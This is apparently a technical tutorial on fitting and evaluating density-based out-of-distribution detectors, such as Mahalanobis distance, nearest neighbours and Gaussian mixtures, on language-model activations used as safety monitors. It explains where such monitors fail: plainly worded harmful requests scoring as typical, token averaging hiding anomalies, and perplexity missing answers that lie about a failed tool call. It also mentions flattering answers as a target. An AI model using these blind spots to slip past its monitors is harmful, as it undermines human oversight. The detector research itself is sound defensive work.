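# Fitting and Evaluating Density-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors on Neural Network Activations

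## What a density-based detector does and how it is judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data used to build a model or a monitor attached to it. To build a density-based detector, developers run the network on ordinary, harmless inputs (the benign data), record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at an internal layer, and estimate where the benign activations lie. Each new input then receives a density score, which grows as the input's activations move away from the benign ones. The detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

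Much of the method comes from image classification. A network trained to tell animals apart will label a photograph of a car as an animal, often with high confidence, and an OOD detector should flag the photograph before that happens. Researchers have since applied the same scores to language models, hoping to catch jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), deceptive answers and other failures that a safety classifier has seen no examples of. In both settings, the detector's definition of normal comes entirely from the benign data, so the choice of those data largely determines what it flags and how accurate it appears.

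### From a text to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, though papers also call it a hidden state, an embedding or a feature. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model of 30 layers yields 3,000 vectors, and each can be long. For example, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses vectors of 2,560 numbers from Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters.

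Most density scores take one vector per text, so builders must choose a layer and reduce its token vectors to one, which is called pooling. One common option is to keep only the last token's vector. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chat systems, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. The other common option is to average the vectors of all tokens, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) does for both the input and the output of a text-generating model.

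Averaging a text's token activations before scoring them can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which each ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed on the mean can tell them apart, even though every token in the anomalous texts is out of place. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, avoids the problem by scoring each token position separately and keeping the largest distance.

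How much pooling matters depends on what the network learned to do. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They then added a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the benign mean relative to the spread of the benign data in each direction. The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the harmful conversations, averaged over eight test sets, one with the kind of harm it was trained on and seven with kinds absent from its training data. Adding a distance on the guard model's last-token activations raised this to 44.8%, but mean pooling raised it only to 39.3%. With activations from the original model, before the safety fine-tuning, the last token and the mean gave almost equal results (39.4%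 and 39.3%). Their explanation is that the fine-tuning attached the safe/unsafe classifier to the last token and so enriched that position in particular. This is not enough evidence for a general rule in favour of the last token. For a sentiment classifier built on the older RoBERTa model, *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports the best detection from averaging over all tokens and all layers, well ahead of the default single-token vector from the last layer.

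The choice of layer is equally open. Feng and colleagues use the last hidden layer, and *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, uses the second-to-last. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fits a separate Gaussian distribution at every layer. An input can look ordinary at one layer and strange at another, and benign data alone are not enough to determine which layer will separate them from anomalies not yet collected. The experiment therefore needs a separate data split for choosing the layer.

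### Fitting on benign data alone

In the one-class setting, the detector is fitted only on benign examples. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, call this the "online" setting, and it corresponds to catching a bad behaviour the first time it occurs. In their easier "offline" setting, the detector also gets the unlabelled test data, including anomalies, and does modestly better on average. Barkley and colleagues' detector needs only a single mean and covariance over the whole unlabelled benign collection, whereas earlier Mahalanobis detectors for images fitted a separate mean for each labelled class of benign image.

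A supervised probe, by contrast, is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples of two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts. It learns a direction in activation space that separates them. With good labels, it can ignore the many harmless ways in which prompts differ. But it may miss kinds of harm absent from the labels, because training doesn't determine which side of the boundary they will fall on. *AdaptiveGuard* combines elements of both designs. It fits one mean to safe training prompts and another to unsafe ones, and flags an input as OOD only if it is far from both. A familiar kind of attack is close to the unsafe mean, so the detector treats it as in-distribution.

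Other OOD scores use the network's output instead of its activations. Softmax confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top label, and a low value is treated as a sign that the input is OOD. However, networks often remain confident on inputs far from their training data, as with the car given an animal's name. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on safe conversations and treated high perplexity as a sign of something new. Because perplexity averages over tokens, it has the same weakness as mean pooling. It did well on grossly flattering answers, where many words are unusual, but badly on answers that lie about a failed software call, where only a few tokens reveal the lie.

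### Near-OOD and far-OOD

An input x is OOD if its probability density under the benign distribution falls below some small ε, a definition that Hofmann and colleagues adopt. Nobody can evaluate that density for real photographs or conversations, so benchmarks instead use one dataset as in-distribution (ID) and others as OOD.

Researchers sort those other datasets by how closely they resemble the first. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) defines near-OOD images as those that look like the training images but differ in meaning, and far-OOD images as those that differ in both. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used image benchmark, takes CIFAR-10 as an in-distribution set. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. The benchmark treats CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other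 objects, as near-OOD and SVHN, a set of digit images, as far-OOD.

The usual metric for such a pair is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random OOD example scores higher than a random benign one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. With the smallest of three DINOv3 image encoders, Barkley and colleagues' Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.997 against SVHN but 0.864 against CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset. With the largest encoder, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose to 0.970.

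Text shows the same contrast. Hofmann and colleagues tested a summariser trained on BBC news articles. The Mahalanobis distance on the input had an AUROC of 0.998 against chat dialogues, which can fairly be called far-OOD, but only 0.69 against articles from other news outlets (CNN and the Daily Mail). A single "OOD detection accuracy" therefore means little unless one knows what the OOD examples were. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets by meaning. They sorted them by how well existing detectors did, so near-OOD for ImageNet in effect means hard for those detectors.

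Image research also has a convention that does not carry over easily to safety monitoring. *COOkeD* (2025) states that only a semantic shift, the appearance of new classes, counts as OOD, while a covariate shift, such as a change of lighting or style, leaves an image in-distribution. Under this convention, a blurry photograph of a dog is in-distribution if dogs are a known class. But blur can also move the activations, and a detector fitted on sharp photographs has no basis for treating the change as harmless. The counterpart in a language model is a benign shift, in which users bring a new topic, format or language and the inputs move away from the fit data without becoming more dangerous.

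### Untypical does not mean harmful, and harmful does not mean untypical

A density score measures how untypical an input is, not whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues describe the guard model as answering "is this safe?" and the OOD detector as answering "is this something I've seen before?" In their benchmark, they machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Combined with a Mahalanobis distance, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the ordinary safe conversations, it flagged 98.4%, although only the language had changed. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance, the figure fell to 7.6%, and the share of harmful conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. This result is encouraging, but the fix requires someone to notice the new language and check that it is harmless.

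Conversely, a harmful request can look typical if it is written in ordinary English. A short, grammatical request for help with a crime reads much like a request for help with a cover letter. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter fitted on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It is based on the opposite premise, that adversarial prompts by design "must deviate from natural language patterns". But the paper's own results for the standard density scores are evidence against that premise, at least in its general form. A Gaussian mixture model fitted to the safe prompts had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and 0.23 on the similar MaliciousInstruct. A relative variant of the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.36 and 0.39. Values below 0.5 mean that the harmful requests tended to look more typical than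 the safe ones.

Ganguly and colleagues' filter does much better, with 0.97 and 0.83 in its Gaussian-mixture version. It represents each prompt by its position among its nearest neighbours in three embedding models, so the failure of the simpler scores does not prove that no density method could work. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from detecting harm, because the safe test prompts come from the same corpus as the fit data and the harmful ones come from other collections. Differences in source, length or style could therefore help separate them. Some of the filter's features also depend on which other prompts are in the same test batch.

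In monitoring, a high density score is a reason to look closer, but it does not establish that anything is wrong, and a low score does not guarantee safety.

### Measures of success

AUROC summarizes how a detector ranks examples across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Two rates measure its performance at that threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign examples it flags, and recall is the share of target examples (OOD or harmful) it flags. Papers usually fix one rate and report the other.

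FPR at 95% recall, often written FPR@95, is the fraction of benign examples flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the targets. Recall at a fixed FPR is the fraction of targets caught at the threshold that gives the chosen FPR. Feng and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations exceed it, and report how many harmful ones do. The second metric suits a monitor better because there is so much harmless traffic. A system that handles a million harmless conversations a day raises 10,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1% and 500,000 at 50%.

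These measures can disagree about which detector is better. Suppose two detectors score 1,000 benign and 100 OOD examples. Detector A scores every OOD example above 950 of the benign ones and below the other 50. Detector B scores 60 OOD examples above all the benign ones and the other 40 above exactly half of them. The probability that a random OOD example outscores a random benign one is 0.95 for A and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 for B. An FPR of 1% allows ten benign examples above the threshold. At that FPR, B catches 60 OOD examples and A catches none, because 50 benign examples score above every OOD example in A.

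| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 0% | 60% |
| FPR at 95% recall | 5% | 50% |

The case is extreme but plausible. A's 50 high-scoring benign examples could be the Swahili conversations, which are harmless but further from the fit data than any attack.

Milder reversals occur in published results. In a supplementary comparison by Feng and colleagues, the guard model with both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance beat the guard model with Mahalanobis distance alone at 1% FPR, by 44.8% recall to 43.1%. At 2% FPR the order was the other way round, 50.2% to 56.3%. (Their main results put the two at 45.7% and 44.8% for 1% FPR, so a gap of a point or two should not carry much weight.)

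Papers differ in which examples they call positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD examples as the positives, and Ganguly and colleagues do the same with harmful prompts. Hofmann and colleagues treat in-distribution examples as the positives. They set the threshold so that 95% of these pass, and their "FPR95" is the share of OOD examples that also pass. Subtracting it from 100% gives recall at an FPR of 5% in the sense used above. For the BBC summariser and the CNN and Daily Mail articles, their Mahalanobis FPR95 of 92.2% means a recall of 7.8%, compared with 5% for flagging at random. The AUROC of 0.69 for the same pair makes the detector look considerably better.

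### Four roles for the data

Every such number depends on four sets of data. Builders use the benign examples in the fit set to compute the detector's mean and covariance, or store them as neighbours. They use the selection set to choose the layer, pooling and other settings. They then set the threshold using the scores of fresh benign examples, which make up the calibration set. The evaluation set contains both benign and OOD examples, and builders use it only once, to report results.

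Some published work uses the same data to choose a detector's settings or threshold and to test it. Zhang and colleagues criticise several earlier papers for choosing settings on the test samples, which makes the results too optimistic. For CIFAR-10 they reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for selection, together with 1,000 OOD images from 20 categories that do not appear in the evaluation. In the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, the same 2,160 safe conversations set the threshold and serve as the benign traffic in the test. The 1% FPR therefore holds by construction, and the scores of about 22 conversations determine the threshold.

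## How the main scores are computed and fitted

### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest description of where benign activations lie is a Gaussian distribution, because a mean and a covariance determine it completely. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the activation vectors of the n examples in the fit set, each a list of d numbers. Fitting the Gaussian takes two averages:

μ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ zᵢ

S = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

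The covariance S is a d × d matrix, with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. A new activation z has the squared Mahalanobis distance

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

The fitted Gaussian's log density is a constant minus half of D², so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by density.

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, and the second is four.

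With correlated coordinates, the same arithmetic works along the eigenvectors of S, the directions in which the benign data vary without correlation:

D²(z) = ∑ⱼ lⱼ²/λⱼ

Here lⱼ is the coordinate of z − μ along the jth eigenvector and λⱼ is the benign variance in that direction. Dividing each lⱼ by √λⱼ is called whitening, and the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening.

Every direction therefore counts equally, however little the benign data vary in it. This makes the score sensitive to small, unusual offsets, but in high dimensions the combined variation in the other directions can hide them. If the data are Gaussian and the fit is exact, each direction adds 1 to a benign input's D² on average. With 2,560 dimensions, benign inputs then have an average D² of 2,560, with a standard deviation of about 72. An input that is ordinary except for one offset of four standard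 deviations scores about 15 above average, which is well within the benign spread but would be obvious in two dimensions.

### Class means and the background distribution

For image classifiers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class c its own mean μ_c but kept one covariance for all classes. To estimate it, they subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class and average the products as before. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

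D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

They justify the shared covariance by noting that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given z has exactly the form that a softmax output layer computes. They infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow such a distribution. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions could lead to the same output layer.

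Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how much the class means contribute to detection. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN digits as the OOD data, the class-mean score and a single global Gaussian both had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.893 for plain Euclidean distance from the mean. They then split the Mahalanobis distance by eigenvector. The nine directions of largest variance were enough to classify the images with 94.1% accuracy, but gave an AUROC of only 0.881. The remaining 503 directions gave 0.941, although a classifier restricted to them was only 20.5% accurate. The detector's signal was therefore mostly in directions that the classifier barely uses. This is encouraging for safety monitors, whose benign data usually have no class labels, because a single Gaussian did as well as the class-mean score in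 this test.

The pattern can reverse when the OOD data are closer to the benign data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took CIFAR-100 as in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as OOD. There the two sets differed along the 120 directions of largest variance and looked alike along the rest. The many uninformative directions still contributed a large part of D², and the AUROC was 0.750. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀:

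RMD(z) = min over c of [D²_c(z) − D²₀(z)]

The background Gaussian is fitted to the same training data, ignoring class labels. Along directions where all classes look alike, it nearly coincides with the class Gaussian, so their terms cancel. Along directions that separate the classes, the background Gaussian is wider, so a difference remains. The AUROC rose to 0.811. In a simulation where only one dimension carried signal, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

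The relative score's gain over the plain distance depends on how much irrelevant variation the activations contain. On CLINC, a set of user queries that includes out-of-scope requests, Ren and colleagues' relative score raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 with a pretrained BERT language model. After they fine-tuned BERT on the in-distribution queries, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning leaves mostly features that help to separate the classes, with little irrelevant variation to subtract.

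If a monitor has only one benign class, the background Gaussian must be fitted to a different, broader dataset, such as general text for a monitor of customer-service chats. Otherwise, the class and background Gaussians would be identical, and every input would score zero. With general text as the background, a low score means that the input fits the benign data better than it fits general text, so the choice of background data also affects the result.

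### Length-normalised activations

If the Gaussian model holds, the lengths of high-dimensional vectors should also all be close to √(trace(S) + ‖μ‖²). *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many image networks the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. In those networks, the distance largely followed the length of the vector. Inputs with short vectors scored as typical whether or not they were OOD, which explains why some detectors classified images of a single colour as in-distribution.

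One fix is to divide each activation by its length, z/‖z‖, before computing the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new input. This has no settings to tune and reduced the error for 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks tested. It made detection slightly worse in one network where the lengths already matched the Gaussian model. Normalising also discards the length, so the detector can't catch anomalies that show up only in the length.

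### Making the covariance invertible

The formula for D² uses S⁻¹, which exists only if the fit set varies in every direction. A set of n examples around one mean spans at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 benign texts and 2,560 dimensions, at least 1,561 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero. Even with more examples than dimensions, the smallest variances are hard to estimate, and D² divides by them. Builders have four common ways of dealing with these problems.

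A ridge term replaces S with S + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to the variance in every direction, so no variance is zero. A very large λ makes all variances nearly equal, so the ranking approaches that of Euclidean distance. The builder has to choose λ, and a value that suits one layer may be far too small for another whose activations are ten times larger.

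The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero variances and drops the directions with zero variance. It needs no λ, though software still needs a cutoff below which a variance counts as zero. If the example above had a third coordinate that was 0 for every benign input, the point (0, 0, 2) would differ from everything in the fit set. Its squared distance would be 0 with the pseudo-inverse, the same as the mean's, but 4/0.01 = 400 with a ridge of 0.01. The pseudo-inverse ignores directions in which the benign examples don't vary, while a small ridge gives them more weight than any others. A deviation in such a direction could be a strong warning sign, or it could mean only that the fit set is small.

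Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after the statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, mixes S with a multiple of the identity:

S_LW = (1 − α)S + αmI, where m = trace(S)/d

Because m is the average variance, shrinkage lowers large variances and raises small ones. A formula estimates, from the fit set alone, the α that minimizes the expected squared error in the covariance, so the method needs neither OOD data nor a search over settings. In the two-dimensional example, m is 2.125. With α = 0.1, the variances 4 and 0.25 become 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances of (2, 0) and (0, 2) change from 1 and 16 to 1.05 and 9.1. But the best α for estimating a covariance may not be the best for detecting anomalies, because shrinkage reduces the weight of the low-variance directions, which carried the signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test.

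Projection on principal components goes further by keeping only the k eigenvectors with the largest variances, often enough to cover a fixed share of the total such as 90%, and computing the distance within that subspace. This makes the matrix small and easy to invert. But the distance no longer reflects anything unusual outside the subspace, which can worsen detection, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's AUROC of 0.881 from the top nine components shows. ViM, another score in Müller and Hein's comparison, instead measures the length of the part of the activation outside the main subspace and combines it with the classifier's outputs.

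Projection can also serve as a filter before some other score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, replace each activation with its reconstruction from the top k eigenvectors,

ẑ = PPᵀ(z − μ) + μ,

where the columns of P are those eigenvectors. Fitting P on all the training data improved many scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. For fine-tuned vision transformers it worked better to fit a separate P for each class and use the one for the class that the network predicts. Without class labels, only the global version is available.

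*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance dynamically instead of keeping it fixed after fitting. In its tests on near-OOD images, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.69 to 0.80.

### Nearest neighbours

A single Gaussian can fail badly when the benign data form separate groups. Suppose that along some direction half of the benign prompts cluster around −5 and half around 5, each group with variance 1. The fitted Gaussian then has mean 0 and variance 26. An input at 0 resembles neither group, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible value. A typical benign prompt at 5 scores 25/26, or about 0.96, so the detector would rank the input at 0 as more normal than almost all the benign prompts.

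A k-nearest-neighbour score avoids this because it does not assume any particular shape. The detector stores the benign activations and measures how far the new one is from its kth closest neighbour among them:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

This is another way to estimate density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within distance r of z, the density near z is roughly k/(n·c·rᵈ), where c is a constant, so for a given k, a larger r means a lower density. In the example, the input at 0 is several units from its nearest neighbours, while most benign prompts have neighbours very close.

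Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to image networks and found that it works much better when the vectors are normalised to the same length. On ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted about 99% of OOD images without normalisation, but 38% with it. In their network, ordinary images had longer vectors than OOD images, so two ordinary images could be far apart simply because both vectors were long. Müller and Hein found that ordinary images do not have longer vectors in every network, but normalisation removes the effect of length whichever kind of image has the longer vectors.

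The main setting is k, which Sun and colleagues chose by validation from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000. They selected 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, or roughly 0.1% to 0.4% of each training set. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced k to 10, the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution hardly changed (39.2% against 38.5%). So k should grow with the size of the fit set. By this rule, k would be below 10 for a benign set of 2,000 texts, though a ratio found on photographs may not suit text. Averaging the distances to the k closest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the kth.

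Sun and colleagues also ran a standard normality test on the activations of each class, and it rejected the hypothesis that they were Gaussian. That doesn't settle which score is better, since with enough data such a test rejects normality even when the departures are harmless. Müller and Hein's length-normalised Mahalanobis distance beat the nearest-neighbour score on all 44 of their ImageNet networks. One plausible reason is that the nearest-neighbour score uses Euclidean distance, which doesn't rescale the directions, so harmless variation in a few wide directions can hide a small offset in a narrow one. The narrow direction can be detected from the neighbours if the fit set is dense enough, but perhaps not with a few thousand examples in thousands of dimensions.

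### Local outlier factor

Benign groups can also differ in how tightly they cluster. Templated prompts might be 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, and free-form questions 1 from theirs. An input 0.5 from its nearest templated prompt is unusual for that group, but its nearest-neighbour distance is only half that of an ordinary free-form question.

The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. For each stored neighbour o, it takes the reach, which is the distance from z to o or the distance from o to its own kth neighbour, whichever is larger. Then

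density(z) = 1/(average reach from z to its k neighbours)

LOF(z) = (average density of those neighbours)/density(z).

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbours. In the example, the odd input has a density of about 1/0.5 = 2 and its neighbours have densities of about 1/0.1 = 10, so its LOF is about 10/2 = 5. Ordinary free-form questions have LOFs near 1.

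With this correction, changing one harmless word in a template could also produce a high LOF, because almost any change is large compared with the spacing in that group. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, which used the same network for both scores, LOF had an AUROC of 0.935 and the nearest-neighbour distance had 0.979. However, CIFAR-10 has ten fairly balanced image classes, which is not the situation LOF is designed for.

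### Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows

A Gaussian mixture describes the benign data as J overlapping groups, each with a weight π_j, a mean and a covariance:

p(z) = ∑ⱼ πⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Sⱼ)

The score is −log p(z). The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between dividing each example among the groups in proportion to how well each group fits it and re-estimating the groups from those assignments. A mixture with J = 2 handles the clusters at −5 and 5 correctly. Lee and colleagues' score is close to a special case in which the class labels define the groups and all groups share one covariance.

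Builders can choose J by how well the mixture predicts held-out benign examples, which takes no OOD data. Estimating the covariances is harder. With 2,560 dimensions, each full covariance has about 3.3 million separate entries, which must be estimated from only that group's share of the fit set. Diagonal or shared covariances need far less data but bring back part of the restriction that the mixture was meant to remove. A mixture should therefore beat a single Gaussian when the benign data form a few large, distinct groups. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the mixture did worse in Müller and Hein's comparison with length-normalised activations. When set to pass 95% of ordinary images, it also passed an average of 56.3% of OOD images, against 34.9% for the Mahalanobis distance.

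A normalizing flow is a neural network f that transforms activations into a standard Gaussian and can run in reverse. Its density follows from the change-of-variables rule:

log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log|det ∂f/∂z|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around z. Training adjusts f to make the benign activations as probable as possible. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to the simplest flow, a linear map that whitens the data. The last term is constant for this flow. A deeper flow can bend the space to fit curved or skewed data, given enough benign examples to learn the shape. It also needs a held-out benign set to decide when to stop training, because a large flow can memorise its fit set.

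There is little direct evidence comparing flows with Gaussians on activations. Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with a one-layer flow for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. The plain score's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.749 to 0.761, but the relative score's fell from 0.810 to 0.783. In this single comparison, subtracting a background score helped more than using a more flexible density.

The scores also differ in what a monitor has to store and compute. In the table, n is the number of examples used for fitting and d is the length of an activation.

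| Score | Stored after fitting | Settings | Main work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one mean | d + d² numbers | Regularisation | One d × d matrix product |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Two or more means, two covariances | Regularisation, background data | Two matrix products |
| k-nearest-neighbour | n × d numbers | k, share of the data kept | Search over n vectors |
| Local outlier factor | n × d numbers, and a density for each example | k | Search over n vectors |
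| Gaussian mixture | J means and covariances | J, form of the covariances | Up to J matrix products |
| Normalizing flow | Network weights | Architecture, length of training | One pass through the flow |

At 2,560 dimensions and four bytes per number, one covariance matrix takes 26 megabytes, and the stored activations of 100,000 benign texts take about a gigabyte. Neither is large compared with the language model. Speed is also rarely an obstacle. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10.3 for a nearest-neighbour search over the full training set and 35.8 for a Mahalanobis detector with a thousand class means.

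### Combining layers

Each of these scores applies to one vector from one layer. Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and found that earlier layers were often better than the last. They combined the distances as a weighted sum, ∑ₗ αₗD²ₗ(z), and fitted the weights αₗ by logistic regression, which learned to separate 1,000 in-distribution images from 1,000 OOD images. The OOD images came from the same dataset that they used for testing, so the test images were new but showed a kind of anomaly already used to fit the weights.

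A further step, tuned on the same validation images, shifts each input image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.939 with the last layer alone, 0.984 with the weighted layers, and 0.991 with the weighted layers and shifted inputs. The shift has no direct counterpart for text, because a token can't change by a small amount.

Learned weights can transfer well or very badly to unfamiliar anomalies, and which will happen can't be predicted from benign data alone. Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning without OOD images, using in-distribution images with small adversarial changes as stand-ins. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, recall on LSUN (a set of scene photographs) at a 5% false-positive rate stayed at 91.4%. For a ResNet trained on the same data, it fell from 90.9% to 56.6%, and recall on SVHN fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Kamoi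 and Kobayashi tested the detector on a kind of OOD data not used in the tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the benign data, the AUROC against LSUN fell only from 0.993 to 0.984, but with CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.979 to 0.688.

Taking the mean or maximum of the scores over layers requires no OOD examples, but the scores must first be on a common scale. A layer with 4,000 dimensions produces squared distances about four times as large as one with 1,000, so it would dominate the mean. The usual solution is to subtract the mean of each layer's score and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on benign examples outside the fit set. The mean suits anomalies that have a weak effect on many layers, while the maximum suits anomalies that stand out in a single layer.

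Taking the maximum over layers also gives benign inputs more chances to be flagged. If the scores from 30 layers were independent and each layer's threshold flagged 1% of benign inputs, 26% of benign inputs would exceed at least one threshold. Real layers' scores are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but the threshold still has to be set on the combined score.

### Combining tokens

The same choices arise over the tokens of a text, where the order of averaging and scoring matters. In a toy example from Hofmann and colleagues, averaging the activations before scoring hides the anomaly, but scoring each token first preserves it. The ordinary tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a Gaussian fitted to them has almost no variance along the direction (1, −1). Both anomalous tokens lie along that direction and get very large distances. These distances can't cancel when averaged because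 they are never negative.

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) does the equivalent for images. It compares the activation at each image position with a library of benign activations and averages the distances to the k closest, which gives a map with one score per position. To flag a whole input, a monitor has to reduce such a map to one value. Averaging the scores dilutes a short anomaly in a long text. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a 2,000-token prompt has a hundred times as many chances of a high score as a 20-token prompt, so longer harmless prompts will tend to outscore shorter ones. Builders can correct for this by standardising the maximum against benign texts of similar length, or they can train a small model to combine the token scores, which may again require labelled anomalies.

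## Theory: how many benign examples a fit needs

A builder who fits a Mahalanobis distance detector on 50,000 benign texts and reuses the same texts as the benign half of the test can get a near-perfect AUROC even when the "OOD" examples come from the same distribution as the benign ones. The statistics behind this error also give a rough estimate of how large the fit set should be.

### Scores inside and outside the fit

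Every fit example pulls the mean towards itself and widens the covariance along its own direction, and both effects lower its own distance. To see by how much, suppose the mean is zero and needs no estimating. Let A be the sum of zⱼzⱼᵀ over the other fit examples, and let q = zᵀA⁻¹z. If z stays out of the fit, its squared distance is about nq. If z joins the fit, A becomes A + zzᵀ, and a standard matrix identity gives

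D²(z) = n · q/(1 + q).

With many examples per dimension, q is close to zero and the two distances nearly agree. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, q averages about 4.5, so a typical benign example scores about 22,700 if it is outside the fit set and 4,100 if it is inside. The fraction q/(1 + q) is always below 1, so no fit example can score above n, however anomalous it is. An anomaly in the fit set with ten times the typical q would score about 4,900, only slightly more than the 4,100 of a typical fit example. Including it in the fit would also make the detector less sensitive to later anomalies in the same direction, a problem that *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* aims to correct.

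When the builder estimates the mean as well, the average score inside the fit follows from algebra alone. (From here on, S has the divisor n − 1 instead of n, which multiplies every distance by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.) The n squared distances always add up to d(n − 1), whatever the data look like, so their mean is d(n − 1)/n. A low average on the fit set is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned anything. For a fresh example the mean depends on the distribution, and for Gaussian data it is

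d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d − 2)).

The full distributions under the Gaussian assumption are

inside the fit: D² ~ ((n − 1)²/n) · Beta(d/2, (n − d − 1)/2)

fresh: D² ~ (d(n² − 1)/(n(n − d))) · F(d, n − d).

Both formulas are standard in industrial quality control, where engineers chart several measurements of a process as one squared distance. The F form is Hotelling's T² distribution. SAS's documentation for *The SHEWHART Procedure* traces the Beta form to Wilks (1962) and to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972). Tracy, Young and Mason (1992) used the Beta form to set control limits for a chemical process in its start-up phase, when engineers have to estimate the mean and covariance from the same batches they are judging. Noor and Djauhari (2010), summarising that work, note that the Beta form applies because the observation is not independent of the estimated mean and covariance.

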